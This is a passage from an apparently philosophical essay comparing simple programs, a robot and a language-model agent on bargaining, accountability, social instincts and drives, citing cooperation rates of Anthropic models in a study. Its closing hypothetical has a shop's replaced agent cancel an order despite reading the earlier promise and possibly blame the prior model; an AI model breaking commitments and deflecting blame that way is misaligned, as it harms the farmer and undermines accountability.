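| Bargain | Fails: cannot agree to anything | Fails: returns moves but cannot accept terms | Fails: cannot agree to anything | Can negotiate terms; open whether it has a stake |
| Mutual accountability | Fails | Fails: cannot tell a complaint from a defection | Fails | Can answer complaints; open whether it accepts them as justified |
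| Social instincts | Fails | Fails | Fails: follows people without concern for them | Fails if feeling is necessary; otherwise open |
| Function or practice | Fails | Fails: its rule never changes | Fails unless it can learn | Probably passes Floridi and Sanders's test; fails Semler's |
| Capability reading | Below instinct | Below instinct | Near the level of a simple insect in a few tasks | Well above instinct in reasoning |
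| Drive reading | Below instinct | Below instinct | Has a designed urge to follow, but no social wants | Below instinct unless trained dispositions count |

A single ranking of machines is misleading because the tit-for-tat program and the robot have different abilities. The program returns favours perfectly but can do nothing else, while the robot can cope with a messy floor but would never return a favour. Neither ability is a step towards the other, and a machine with both would still not understand what it owed anyone.

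Calling machines "below an instinctual level" is therefore fair for the first three systems, though the robot's legs are a partial exception. On the capability reading, it is false of the language-model agent. Anyone who says that *all* existing machines are below instinct must mean the drive reading, and must then decide whether dispositions from training count as drives. The four most capable Anthropic models in Affonso's study all cooperated between 69% and 71.5% of the time, which suggests that training gave them a fairly stable tendency to cooperate. But a thermostat has a stable tendency too, and a tendency to cooperate is not obviously a wish for anyone's company or welfare.

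More experiments could settle only some of the open entries in the last column. Tests with reversed roles and released promises could show whether the agent accepts complaints because they are justified. Without an agreed definition of a stake, they could not show whether anything is at stake for the agent. Nor could they show whether moral agency requires feeling. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar don't think it does, but they still doubt that present agents have the two moral powers.

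It is also unclear what the verdict would apply to. Suppose a shop's agent promises a farmer on Monday that it will take his next delivery of apples even if the price falls. That night the shop switches the agent to a newer model. On Tuesday the price falls, and the agent cancels the order despite reading Monday's promise in its records. The farmer can complain to the shop, which owes him an answer whatever software it uses. If he complains to the agent, it might reply that an earlier model made the promise. A person who takes over a colleague's job can say something similar, but the colleague still exists, and the farmer can ask her why she made the promise.
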